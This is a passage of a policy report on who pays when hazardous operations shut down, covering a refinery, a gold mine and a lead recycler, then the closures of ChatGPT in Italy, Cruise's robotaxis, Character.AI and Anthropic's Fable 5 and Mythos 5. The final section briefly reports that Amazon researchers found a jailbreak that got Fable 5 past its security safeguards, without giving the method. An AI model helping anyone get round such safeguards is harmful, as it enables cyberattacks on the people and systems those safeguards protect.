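The closure quickly ended the danger from refining. With no crude oil passing through the coker, nothing could overload the flare, and the agreement barred Limetree from restarting until it had fixed the causes. Few people can have depended on the fuel, because the refinery had been running for only a few months after more than eight years out of use. But the island lost jobs, with Limetree announcing about 270 layoffs in June 2021. The refinery had supported the island's economy for decades.

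Removing the ammonia and gas took until January 2026, four years and eight months after the order. Nobody reported the catastrophic release that the inspectors had feared, but for at least part of that time the island's safety depended on badly corroded valves.

Limetree's investors and lenders presumably lost the most money, since the refinery sold for a tiny fraction of what they had put into it. Port Hamilton had to hire the contractors who removed the chemicals. Taxpayers probably paid for much of EPA's oversight and air monitoring. *Limetree Bay Refining, LLC et al*, a copy of EPA's enforcement record, lists no penalty for the 2021 order, although the order allowed EPA to seek one separately.

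The harm to residents is harder to total. After the February incident, Limetree supplied bottled water and paid for cleaning. But one man, who drank filtered rainwater and gave it to his sheep, told EPA that he waited two or three weeks for the company to clean his cistern and that it never tested the water afterwards. Another resident, who ate only from her garden, said the oil had killed everything in it.

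The clean-up also depended on finding a buyer. If nobody had bid for the refinery, the ammonia and gas would have remained with a bankrupt company, and the public might have had to pay to remove them.

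## The Summitville mine and the Exide plant: who pays when the operator has no money

After Limetree Bay sold its refinery, EPA could deal with a new owner that was able to hire contractors. No such owner took over the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, whose owner went bankrupt in 1992, or a battery recycling plant near Los Angeles, whose owner, Exide, went bankrupt in 2020. Taxpayers have paid for most of the clean-up at both.

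### Summitville's pumps

The Summitville Consolidated Mining Company, part of the Canadian group Galactic Resources, extracted gold by heaping crushed ore on a waterproof liner and spraying the heap with a cyanide solution, which dissolved the gold as it trickled down to the liner. *The Summitville Story* (Danielson, Alms and McNamara, 1994) traces many of the mine's later problems to the company's decision to install the liner during the winter of 1985–86, against its own consultant's advice. Snowslides tore the liner, and within two weeks of the start of leaching on 5 June 1986, cyanide had leaked through both of the liner's layers.

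By then a great deal of ore lay on top. The company said that moving the ore would be uneconomical, and it had nowhere to store the cyanide solution during a repair. The state let the company install pumps, which had to run constantly, to catch the leaking liquid and return it to the heap. The state also relied on the company's weather data, which came from other places and suggested that the heap would lose more water to evaporation than it gained from rain and snow, but the heap kept filling. Power failures in the summer of 1987 led to nine spills, totalling more than 85,000 gallons. A treatment plant approved in 1989 could not clean the water well or fast enough to stop the water level from rising.

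Danielson, who chaired the state's mining board when the article appeared, and his co-authors argue that the state should have closed the mine as soon as it leaked. With each load of ore added, closing the mine would have achieved less. The state could have banned fresh cyanide, but someone would still have had to run the pumps, and gold sales were paying for them. The company had posted a bond that the state could use to restore the site if the company defaulted. The bond was too small, as everyone involved knew, so the state would have been left with the bill if it had carried out a threat to close the mine.

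The company declared bankruptcy in December 1992 with 11 days' notice, at the start of a severe winter. Its parent and grandparent companies had both guaranteed its promises to the state. But according to a letter from Danielson's law firm, Gersh & Danielson, neither had enough assets to keep the treatment plant running, which cost about $40,000 a month. The EPA took over with emergency funds.

The state had raised the bond several times, most recently by $5 million in July 1992. That increase would have paid to run the treatment plant for about ten years at $40,000 a month, but it would have covered little of the cost of detoxifying nine million tons of ore, capping the waste piles and plugging the old tunnels. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *Summitville Mine, Colorado* reports estimates above $200 million for the full cost, including future water treatment, and student reporters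 at Colorado College put it at $360 million. Even with several more increases of the same size, the public would have paid nearly all of it.

The government also looked for money outside the company. According to High Country News, the Justice Department persuaded a Canadian bank to freeze $152 million in stock belonging to Robert Friedland, the executive who had overseen the mine. He had cut his ties with it in 1990, but government lawyers argued that he was still responsible. The freeze only preserved the assets, and EPA had to keep the pumps running while the dispute continued.

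The mine's water still needs treatment more than 30 years later. Colorado Public Radio's *EPA Tells Colorado To Take Over The Summitville Mine Cleanup* (2018) reported that the state would take over an $18 million treatment plant in 2021 and spend about $2 million a year running it. Coyote Gulch's *Summitville Mine Superfund Site update* (2018) reports that the money comes from fees at landfills around the state, and that fish can live in the river again. The state's project manager told the Colorado College students that the payments would continue "forever".

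### Lead in the soil around Exide

The plant in Vernon, an industrial city just south of downtown Los Angeles, began recycling batteries in 1922, and Exide acquired it in 2000. The law firm Lane Powell notes in *Exide Bankruptcy Highlights Limitations on Environmental Exception for Abandonment* that the plant ran for more than 30 years on "interim" permits. California's Department of Toxic Substances Control suspended its operations in 2013, but a court lifted the suspension. The plant stopped recycling in 2014 and closed for good in 2015. City of Vernon's *Exide Site Mitigation and Restoration Update* attributes the closure to the state department, while LAist reports that the federal government shut the plant over hazardous waste violations.

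LAist reported that the plant had released an estimated 3,500 tons of lead into the surrounding communities. Closing it prevented further emissions but did not remove the lead already in people's gardens, where it does not break down. A state official's presentation, *Exide Project Milestones and Achievements* (Berg, 2026), reports that the department identified about 10,000 residential properties for sampling, all within 1.7 miles of the plant. The department's main clean-up started in 2018. Contractors dig until the soil contains less than 80 parts per million of lead or they reach a depth of 18 inches, then put clean soil on top.

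The department has cleaned the most contaminated properties first. In 2020, Capital & Main reported that the department had neither money nor a firm plan for 4,753 homes with lower readings that were still above 80 parts per million. CALÓ News (2026) reports that by 8 May 2026 the department had cleaned 6,196 of the roughly 10,638 parcels that need new soil, at a cost to taxpayers of $772 million. Some of that money went on the plant itself. For the homes, The LA Local reports that the state had allocated $509 million to clean 5,940 properties, or about $86,000 each. If the remaining 4,400 or so cost the same, the state would need about $380 million more.

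Many of the finished properties may need more work. *Exide lead cleanup leaves fear and frustration in its wake* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) used state records to show that contractors had missed the standard at more than 500 of 3,370 cleaned properties. UC Irvine (2026) reported in April that nearly 70% of cleaned homes still had soil lead above the state's threshold. This is probably partly because crews left soil in place around pipes, walls, fences and tree roots, and some owners asked them not to disturb their plants. The department began retesting such properties in April 2024. Some of the lead may also have come from old paint and petrol, but the source makes little difference to the risk for children who play there.

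### Midlantic and the right to abandon a site

Exide filed for bankruptcy in May 2020. *Recent developments at the intersection of bankruptcy and environmental law*, by Weil, the law firm that represented Exide, says the company had 23 closed sites with more than $200 million in environmental liabilities. The former smelter in Vernon alone cost about $800,000 a month to keep safe. A huge plastic tent held in the lead dust there, and it tended to tear in the heat. According to Lane Powell, the best offers for the site were below $30 million, and every bidder wanted Exide to keep the environmental liabilities or the state to waive them.

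Bankruptcy law lets a company, or the trustee who runs its estate, abandon property that is a burden to the estate. The property then leaves the bankruptcy, and the estate stops paying for it. The U.S. Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986). Quanta Resources, a waste oil processor, had gone bankrupt with about 470,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic carcinogens, at sites in New York and New Jersey. When the trustee abandoned the New York site, he removed the guards and shut down the fire-suppression system, although the containers were leaking. New York spent about $2.5 million on decontamination.

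The Court ruled 5–4 that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law "reasonably designed to protect the public health or safety from identified hazards". Before allowing abandonment, a bankruptcy court must set conditions that adequately protect the public. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, said the states were also trying to protect their budgets, and that it was usually enough to warn them so they could step in. He would have kept an exception to the trustee's power to abandon property for real emergencies, such as dynamite on a furnace in a school basement.

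In a footnote, the majority called the exception "a narrow one" that concerns "imminent and identifiable harm". Lower courts have generally followed the footnote, which makes it harder to block abandonment when the danger develops slowly. The Court also left open whether New York could recover its $2.5 million ahead of other creditors. *Midlantic* can therefore stop a bankrupt company from abandoning a dangerous site, but it does not provide money for the clean-up. Closure can still go ahead, because although bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, the government can still sue to stop a safety violation.

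In October 2020, bankruptcy judge Christopher Sontchi approved a plan that allowed Exide to abandon Vernon. He accepted that the lead was dangerous but found no imminent danger, because lead causes harm over time, the tent contained the worst contamination, and contractors would keep maintaining the site if someone paid them. California could draw on about $26 million that Exide had set aside. State officials had formally declared an "imminent and substantial" endangerment there that same week, according to ABC7's *Exide allowed to abandon Vernon battery recycling plant*. The wording is close to the bankruptcy test, but a regulator can usually meet its own standard by showing that a danger may exist.

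Sontchi wrote in a follow-up letter that Exide "should pay its debts, but it cannot". Lenders with claims on its property ranked ahead of the clean-up, and he had no power to change that ranking.

Exide never abandoned the site, because California accepted the plan's alternative and let the property pass to a trust with about $29 million, while continuing its appeal. Andrews (2021), in *In re Exide Holdings, Inc*, upheld the plan. He ruled that the dispute over abandonment was moot, but also that the plan met the *Midlantic* test. The trustee expected the money to pay for maintaining the site only until the end of 2022.

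Another court could decide a similar case differently. California read *Midlantic* as barring abandonment whenever a site poses an imminent danger and leaving it would break a state safety law. Exide argued that a court could allow abandonment if it set adequate conditions. The Supreme Court's opinion has language supporting each reading. Andrews chose Exide's, but his decision does not bind courts elsewhere, and he expected California to take the case to the Third Circuit.

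The facts also favored Exide, which had contained the dust and set aside money. EPA supported the company because undoing the plan would have endangered settlements covering contaminated sites in other states. A company with leaking tanks and no money would probably lose under either reading, although a court that refused to let it leave would still have to find someone to pay for the guards. The money Exide had set aside, about a third of what the plant's clean-up would cost, also made it easier for the company to leave the rest of the bill to the public.

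### The judgment-proof problem

A shortage of money can also make the damage more likely in the first place. Shavell (1986) showed why with a simple economic model in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so a firm with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 as if it were liability for $30,000.

Take a firm with assets of 10 and a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, but the firm expects to pay only 1, because it would lose at most its assets of 10. Suppose that a precaution costing 3 would cut the chance of an accident to 1 in 50:

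| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | 10 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Expected cost to the firm | 1 | 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 |

The precaution is well worth taking, but the firm is better off without it. It takes precautions as if the harm were 10. More generally, let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. Society does best when *x* + *p(x)h* is as small as possible. A firm that has assets *y*, smaller than *h*, and cares only about its average result will instead minimise *x* + *p(x)y*. The firm may also enter a business it should stay out of. It would enter this one to earn 4, even though the expected harm is 10.

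The problem is less severe when the law holds firms liable only for negligence, because a careful firm then owes no damages. With assets of 35, the firm in the example would skip the precaution if it had to pay for every accident, since its expected cost would be 3.7 with the precaution and 3.5 without it. Under a negligence rule it would take the precaution, because spending 3 would avoid an expected payment of 3.5. With assets of 10, it would skip the precaution under both rules.

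Shavell's model leaves out some reasons firms have to be careful. Managers may fear prison, as he acknowledges, or want to keep a profitable business going. Summitville is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because the company reportedly rushed the liner's installation to meet a bank loan's deadlines for gold production, and it might have done so even if it could have paid for the consequences.

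### Financial assurance

Regulators can require financial assurance, which is money or a guarantee that the operator must provide before it starts. It can be cash, a letter of credit from a bank, insurance, or a surety bond, under which another company promises to pay if the operator defaults. A parent company's guarantee is weaker because a parent often fails along with its subsidiary, as Galactic did.

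Each version has drawbacks. Compulsory insurance makes a firm take proper care if the insurer can observe what the firm does and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, a fully insured firm has even less reason to be careful than one that could lose its own assets. A minimum asset requirement can keep out firms that ought to operate. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause losses of up to several million dollars, but whose expected loss is only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring assets of, say, $2 million would shut out an owner who could easily afford the $100,000. Shavell (2005) reexamined both solutions in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* and found the same weaknesses.

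The amount usually depends on a plan. Colorado law required a bond large enough to carry out the mine's reclamation plan if the operator defaulted, so a mistake in the plan became a mistake in the bond. Summitville's owner had said that the mine would discharge no water, and a bond based on that promise would presumably not have covered treating water for ever. A fund earning 3% a year after inflation would need about $67 million to pay Colorado's current $2 million annual bill indefinitely. (Anyone setting a bond for an AI developer would have even less to go on.)

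EPA does not require a bond for a contaminated site until a clean-up plan is in place, and sometimes there is no plan. The Colorado Sun (2026) describes a former uranium mill whose owner had been under orders since 2014 to investigate the site and produce one, but the work had made little progress. Colorado Legacy Land, which took over the mill in 2018, also took over a uranium mine above a reservoir that supplies Denver, and later abandoned the mine. The Colorado Sun (2023) reported that the state was taking over a $7.3 million bond to keep treating the mine's water but would not know for another year how long the money would last.

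Exide's bonds covered $62 million of the more than $200 million in liabilities at its closed sites. It had set aside $26.5 million for Vernon, where cleaning the plant alone would cost about $75 million. These examples show that a regulator can hold a substantial sum and still be tens of millions of dollars short. They don't show how often financial assurance falls short, because a company that pays for its own clean-up never has to use its bond.

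Another option is to pay the government's clean-up claim before the lenders' claims. Lane Powell reports that nearly 20 states have some version of this rule, though California does not. The rule would give lenders a reason to check how a company handles its waste before lending to it. But the government could still collect only from what a bankrupt company owns, and Lane Powell doubts that either a bond or a higher-priority claim could have covered the cost of cleaning thousands of homes.

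Colorado now demands much more money before mining begins. Its project manager at Summitville told the Colorado College students that companies must provide hundreds of millions of dollars. A regulator can best insist on this before it issues a permit, when the company still wants the permit and there is no hazard to manage. Colorado obtained its last $5 million increase at Summitville six years after the liner began to leak and five months before the company went bankrupt.

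## ChatGPT in Italy, Cruise in California and Character.AI: three outcomes for AI services under pressure

A closed AI service leaves no physical site to maintain and no pollution to clean up. Its operator can usually switch it off for a whole country within a day or two and switch it back on just as quickly. It is harder to decide what the operator must show before it resumes. Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline in 2023 and let it return four weeks later. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis the same year, and they never came back. Nobody ordered Character.AI, a chatbot service popular with teenagers, to close. It went bankrupt in October 2026, and a buyer plans to keep it running.

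### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the bug from the press and began an investigation that soon went well beyond it. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order that barred OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), a later decision in the same case, gives the grounds:

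- OpenAI had not properly told people, including those who never used ChatGPT, what it did with their data.
- It had no legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

The Garante's order limited data processing under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It amounted to a closure order because ChatGPT cannot answer someone in Italy without processing that person's data. The Garante did not have to block the website. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, OpenAI cut off Italian users itself and offered to cooperate.

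The Garante issued its order without first hearing from OpenAI, having found only that the company's practices might break the law. But on 3 April OpenAI offered to meet, and two days later it spoke to the Garante's board by video. A restaurant owner would get a hearing about as soon under the American model code.

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023). The table combines some of them and adds OpenAI's response, as the 2024 decision describes it.

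| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how training uses personal data, and show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the registration page |
| Stop citing the contract with users as the legal basis for training | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data | 30 April | Added online forms |
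| Let people correct false information about themselves, or have their data erased if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but was still researching correction |
| Ask users' ages and keep minors out | 30 April | Blocked under-13s; asked those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed |
| Propose a way to verify ages | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, in September |
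| Run a public information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and notices in newspapers without agreeing them first |

The Italian regulator would lift the ban once OpenAI had met the conditions due by 30 April. OpenAI wrote on 28 April that it had met them, and ChatGPT returned that day. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* lists a more visible privacy policy and a new opt-out form among the changes.

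Most of the conditions required notices, forms and a question about age, which a competent web team could produce in under three weeks. The age check relied on users to tell the truth. It also let in teenagers who said they had a parent's permission, although the Garante had asked for a check that excluded minors.

The condition on false information was different, because nobody knew how to stop a language model from making false statements about people. The Garante seems to have anticipated this, since it allowed OpenAI to erase a person's data where correcting it was not technically possible. ChatGPT therefore reopened with this hazard still present. OpenAI later said that its accuracy measures were by nature always under development, and cited a November 2023 study in which its models made fewer false statements than those of its main competitors. The Garante concluded in 2024 that the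 problem was "far from resolved".

Accepting a partial remedy was reasonable here because false statements about people harm one person at a time, and a person who finds one can complain. The same compromise would not work for a hazard where a single bad answer could cause a disaster.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, about 1.6% of the company's 2023 revenue. Of this, €9 million was for failings in transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not notifying the Garante of the March 2023 bug, which had potentially affected 440 Italian users. The remaining €5.68 million was for the unsatisfactory information campaign. The Garante treated this failure as serious because the campaign had been one of the conditions for ChatGPT's return. Once the service was running again, however, the Garante had much less leverage over the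 conditions still outstanding.

OpenAI had argued that it was a small research organisation with limited resources and had not expected ChatGPT to become a major consumer product. The Garante answered that companies must have the resources their activities require and cannot use a lack of resources to excuse violations. American coal-mining rules treat operators who cannot afford to comply in much the same way. OpenAI's argument was also factually weak, since its revenue in 2023 was just over $1 billion.

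In March 2026 a Rome court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data processing. OpenAI had no EU base when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's EU base on 15 February 2024. The court held that the Garante should have sent its unfinished case to Ireland at that point. The Garante had sent only the part about inaccurate information, because it considered that violation ongoing and the others over.

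PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI formed the Irish company four days after the bug, though the court made no finding about why it did so. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the fine as the only one of its kind in Europe. OpenAI had provided a guarantee for the full €15 million while it appealed, and the court cancelled the guarantee too.

The judgment leaves the emergency power largely intact, since the court noted that a national authority may still take urgent provisional measures when another country's regulator has the lead. An authority in the Garante's position could probably stop a service again, but would have to leave any lasting penalty to the Irish regulator. In early 2025 the Garante also used its power to limit data processing against two Chinese companies that run the chatbot DeepSeek, according to its annual account (Garante,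 2026).

### How the ban affected Italian programmers

The ban let economists observe what people do when an AI service suddenly disappears. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain over the four working days from 27 March and the four from 3 April. They used difference-in-differences, as Olenski did for nursing home closures. For most measures, they recorded whether a person had done a particular kind of work on a given day.

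The researchers found no significant change in Italian users' overall output. On an average day, about 23% of users did some productive work on the site. This share rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 1 point unlikely. Italian users closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and other tasks), from a low starting level, but this result weakened when the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes.

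Less experienced programmers, those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did slightly better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The second finding easily held up after the correction, but the first was less secure. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in ways beginners could not spot, though they acknowledge that ChatGPT may have just distracted them. Neither explanation necessarily applies to today's much more capable models.

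An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that the ban cut Italian developers' output by about 50% for two business days. That figure covered only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Total activity and two broader measures of output showed no significant change. The 2024 paper replaces this version, so the 50% figure is a poor guide to the closure's effect.

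Both versions also examine whether people tried to get around the ban. A virtual private network (VPN) can make someone in Milan appear to be in another country. On the first working day after the ban, the share of Italian Google searches about VPNs was 52 percentage points higher, on Google's relative scale, than expected from trends elsewhere in the EU. It averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to an anonymity network, rose by roughly 9%, while use of ordinary Tor connections hardly changed.

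This is good evidence that people looked for a way around the ban, but weaker evidence that many found one. The researchers had no daily figures on VPN use, and a 9% rise in the use of a specialist tool could account for very few of ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy. Many employers also forbid VPNs and Tor on work devices. Some users may have switched to GitHub's coding assistant, which used OpenAI's technology and stayed available throughout the ban.

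Anyone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still gave OpenAI personal data, and OpenAI would have found it harder to recognise them as Italian. The ban also left OpenAI's existing models in use elsewhere, so someone in Paris could still ask about a person in Rome and get a false answer.

### Cruise's driverless taxis

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, held permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run driverless cars. In August 2023 another state agency allowed it to charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, while it investigated. Cruise agreed, so the state restricted the service before it moved to close it.

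On the night of 2 October, a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her, then stopped. Its software misread the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, with immediate effect. Its announcement relied on several grounds in the state's regulations:

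- The cars were not safe for the public.
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.
- Its conduct made testing on public roads an unreasonable risk.
- The safety of people on the road required an immediate suspension.

The misrepresentation finding concerned a meeting the day after the crash. The department said Cruise had shown it video of the first impact and stop but not of the dragging, which the department learned about from another agency. Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that poor internet connections had probably interrupted the playback, and that employees who knew about the dragging had failed to mention it. The firm found no proof of a deliberate attempt to mislead. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with the national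 road safety agency, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver, but two days after the suspension it chose to stop running its driverless cars nationwide. The parked cars endangered no one, and customers could still take an ordinary cab or, in San Francisco, a driverless taxi from Waymo, a competitor owned by Google's parent company.

The fault was fairly easy to repair. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. But this did not end the suspension, which was indefinite and would be lifted only when Cruise had met the department's requirements. Fixing one fault could not show that the cars would handle the next unusual crash safely, and the department also had reason to doubt what Cruise told it.

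Cruise's chief executive resigned that November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it slowly resumed testing in other states with people behind the wheel. California had not restored Cruise's driverless permits by 10 December 2024, when General Motors said it would stop funding the taxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and moved the technical work into driver-assistance features for its own cars.

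General Motors did not blame the suspension, but it probably contributed, because it had kept Cruise out of its main market for over a year while Waymo expanded there. General Motors had the money to continue, and Waymo's service suggests that driverless taxis could meet the state's standards. General Motors decided that catching up was not worth the cost.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

Character.AI lets people create chatbots, give them a name, personality and voice, and talk to them for as long as they like. In 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* describes several lawsuits accusing the company and its backer Google of releasing a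 reckless product that emotionally and sexually abused minors.

Regulators questioned Character.AI but did not order it to stop its service. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission required Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected minors, according to MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* (2025). The following month Character.AI announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from 25 November, though they could still use the characters to make videos and stories. Until then, teenagers had a limit of two hours a day, which the company planned to reduce gradually, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*.

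In explaining the change, Character.AI mentioned concerns about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If long, intimate conversations are themselves the danger, a better filter for harmful messages will not remove it. The company withdrew open-ended chat from teenagers, the group most at risk, and left the rest of the service open. This is one of the few options an operator has when it cannot make a function safe.

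The restriction depends on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI planned to combine its own age model, which analyses users' chats and accounts, with checks by an outside company, Persona. Such checks are inexact. The selfie test that Yoti offered OpenAI in 2023 was off by 1.79 years on average, enough to mistake many 17-year-olds for adults.

### Bankruptcy and the proposed sale

Character.AI, which investors had once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 while losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On 2 December it announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app and business. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* puts the price at just over $32 million in "cash and other valuable consideration". CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* puts the cash portion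 at $24.7 million and reports that the buyer is a new company backed by a venture fund called Octave. A Disney affiliate bid another $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

A judge must still approve the sale. According to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026), the Delaware bankruptcy court has set aside 7 and 8 December for the hearing, and Character.AI expects to complete the sale around the end of the month.

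Forty-two state attorneys general oppose a sale of Character.AI users' chats. Their objection, filed on 20 November, covers more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million whose owners gave an age under 18 when they registered. Some users had written about self-harm, eating disorders or thoughts of suicide. According to Infobae, the states complain that the contract would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data after the sale. They also say that Smirks and Pangs was created the day before it was selected as an opening bidder, and that it has not disclosed its owners or funding. At a minimum, they want the court to exclude the most sensitive data from the sale and attach conditions that protect users.

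Character.AI replies that it is selling a working service, not a database, and that users can keep their characters and chat histories only if their information moves with the service. It says the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of under-18s. That answers part of the objection, but the buyer would presumably still receive the account and data of a 15-year-old who registered as an adult and got past the age checks.

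The safety duties the buyer would take on are much less clear. Character.AI adopted the limit on teenagers' chats as its own policy, so a new owner could presumably change it unless a law or the sale order prevented this. The buyer of the Limetree Bay refinery, by contrast, had to join the agreement that set the conditions for reopening. General laws will still apply to Smirks and Pangs. Since January 2026, for example, California has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But no agency licenses chatbot companies the way states license nursing homes, so nobody has to check whether the buyer is competent before it takes over.

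The buyer will also be under financial pressure. At the rate Character.AI was losing money in October, the cash price would cover about three months of losses. The buyer will have to cut costs or earn more from users, who already spend an average of two hours a day on the service. Safety staff and age checks cost money, and limits on use reduce income, so all three are obvious things to cut.

Families who have sued Character.AI may recover little, and the service they blame may continue under another owner. A buyer in bankruptcy can usually take a company's assets free of earlier claims against the seller, which leaves claimants to share whatever sale money remains after lenders and costs are paid.

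### Why the endings differed

The three outcomes do not correspond to how much of the danger each operator removed. ChatGPT returned to Italy although OpenAI could not stop it from making false statements about people. Cruise repaired the fault that had caused its car to drag a pedestrian, but its service never reopened. Character.AI barred teenagers from its most worrying function but stayed open to adults throughout, and it may soon belong to an owner that never promised to keep that restriction.

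The outcomes differed partly because the regulators set different kinds of conditions for reopening. The Garante gave OpenAI a list of specific tasks with dates, so both sides could tell when OpenAI had finished. California asked Cruise to satisfy officials that its cars were safe, which is closer to what the public wants from a regulator but much harder to demonstrate. A regulator that uses a checklist may reopen a service that is still dangerous, while one that requires proof of safety may keep a service closed long after the operator has repaired the known fault.

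Commercial prospects also mattered. ChatGPT was growing fast, so OpenAI had a strong reason to do what Italy asked, whereas General Motors was behind a stronger competitor and had other uses for its money. Character.AI could no longer afford to run its service, but the app and its users were still worth something to a buyer. A regulator that wants a service to stop permanently cannot rely on bankruptcy, because software is cheap to transfer and a new owner can restart the service with the same model and users.

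## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick, reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The closure lasted 19 days. Unlike Character.AI, Anthropic was not short of money, having recently raised $65 billion. But neither Anthropic nor any other developer had a way to build safeguards that nobody can get around.

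### Release, shutdown and return

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into working attacks. It considered the model too dangerous for the public and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of these partners and Fable 5, which used the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, to the public.

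Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. It got Fable 5 to do some security work that the safeguards were supposed to block. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), a reconstruction based on interviews with people on several sides.

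| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the treasury secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | Officials ask Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models; the Commerce Department's letter arrives just after 5 p.m.; both models are offline by 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | The department lets certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again |
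| 30 June | The department withdraws its controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### How a restriction became a closure

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic now needed a government licence before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. On paper, the order only restricted access, since American citizens and permanent residents living in the United States could have kept using both models.

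Anthropic could not carry out the order. An internet company may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. The order took effect immediately and carried criminal and civil penalties, so serving even one foreign user by mistake was a legal risk. American business customers were no easier to sort, because their staff could include foreigners. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes one such customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada.

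Mythos 5 had few users, all at organisations that Anthropic had chosen, but those organisations presumably employed foreigners too. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted the foreign employees of every organisation on an approved list. If he had done so two weeks earlier, Mythos 5 could probably have stayed available to the people using it for defence.

Officials had wanted a full closure. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), they spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. No statute clearly lets the Commerce Department order an AI company to stop serving Americans, but an export rule had the same effect because Anthropic could not apply it selectively.

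*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the ban on foreign employees might also keep some of the researchers needed to fix the problem away from the model. EPA's agreement with Limetree Bay had avoided a similar problem by exempting the work needed to empty the refinery. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until 26 June, and then only for Mythos 5.

Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout, so most customers had an alternative. But Legion, which sued the government on 23 June, called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential". It argued that AI develops so fast that a company cannot catch up after losing access to a model. This is a litigant's description of its own losses, and probably few customers were hurt as badly in 19 days.

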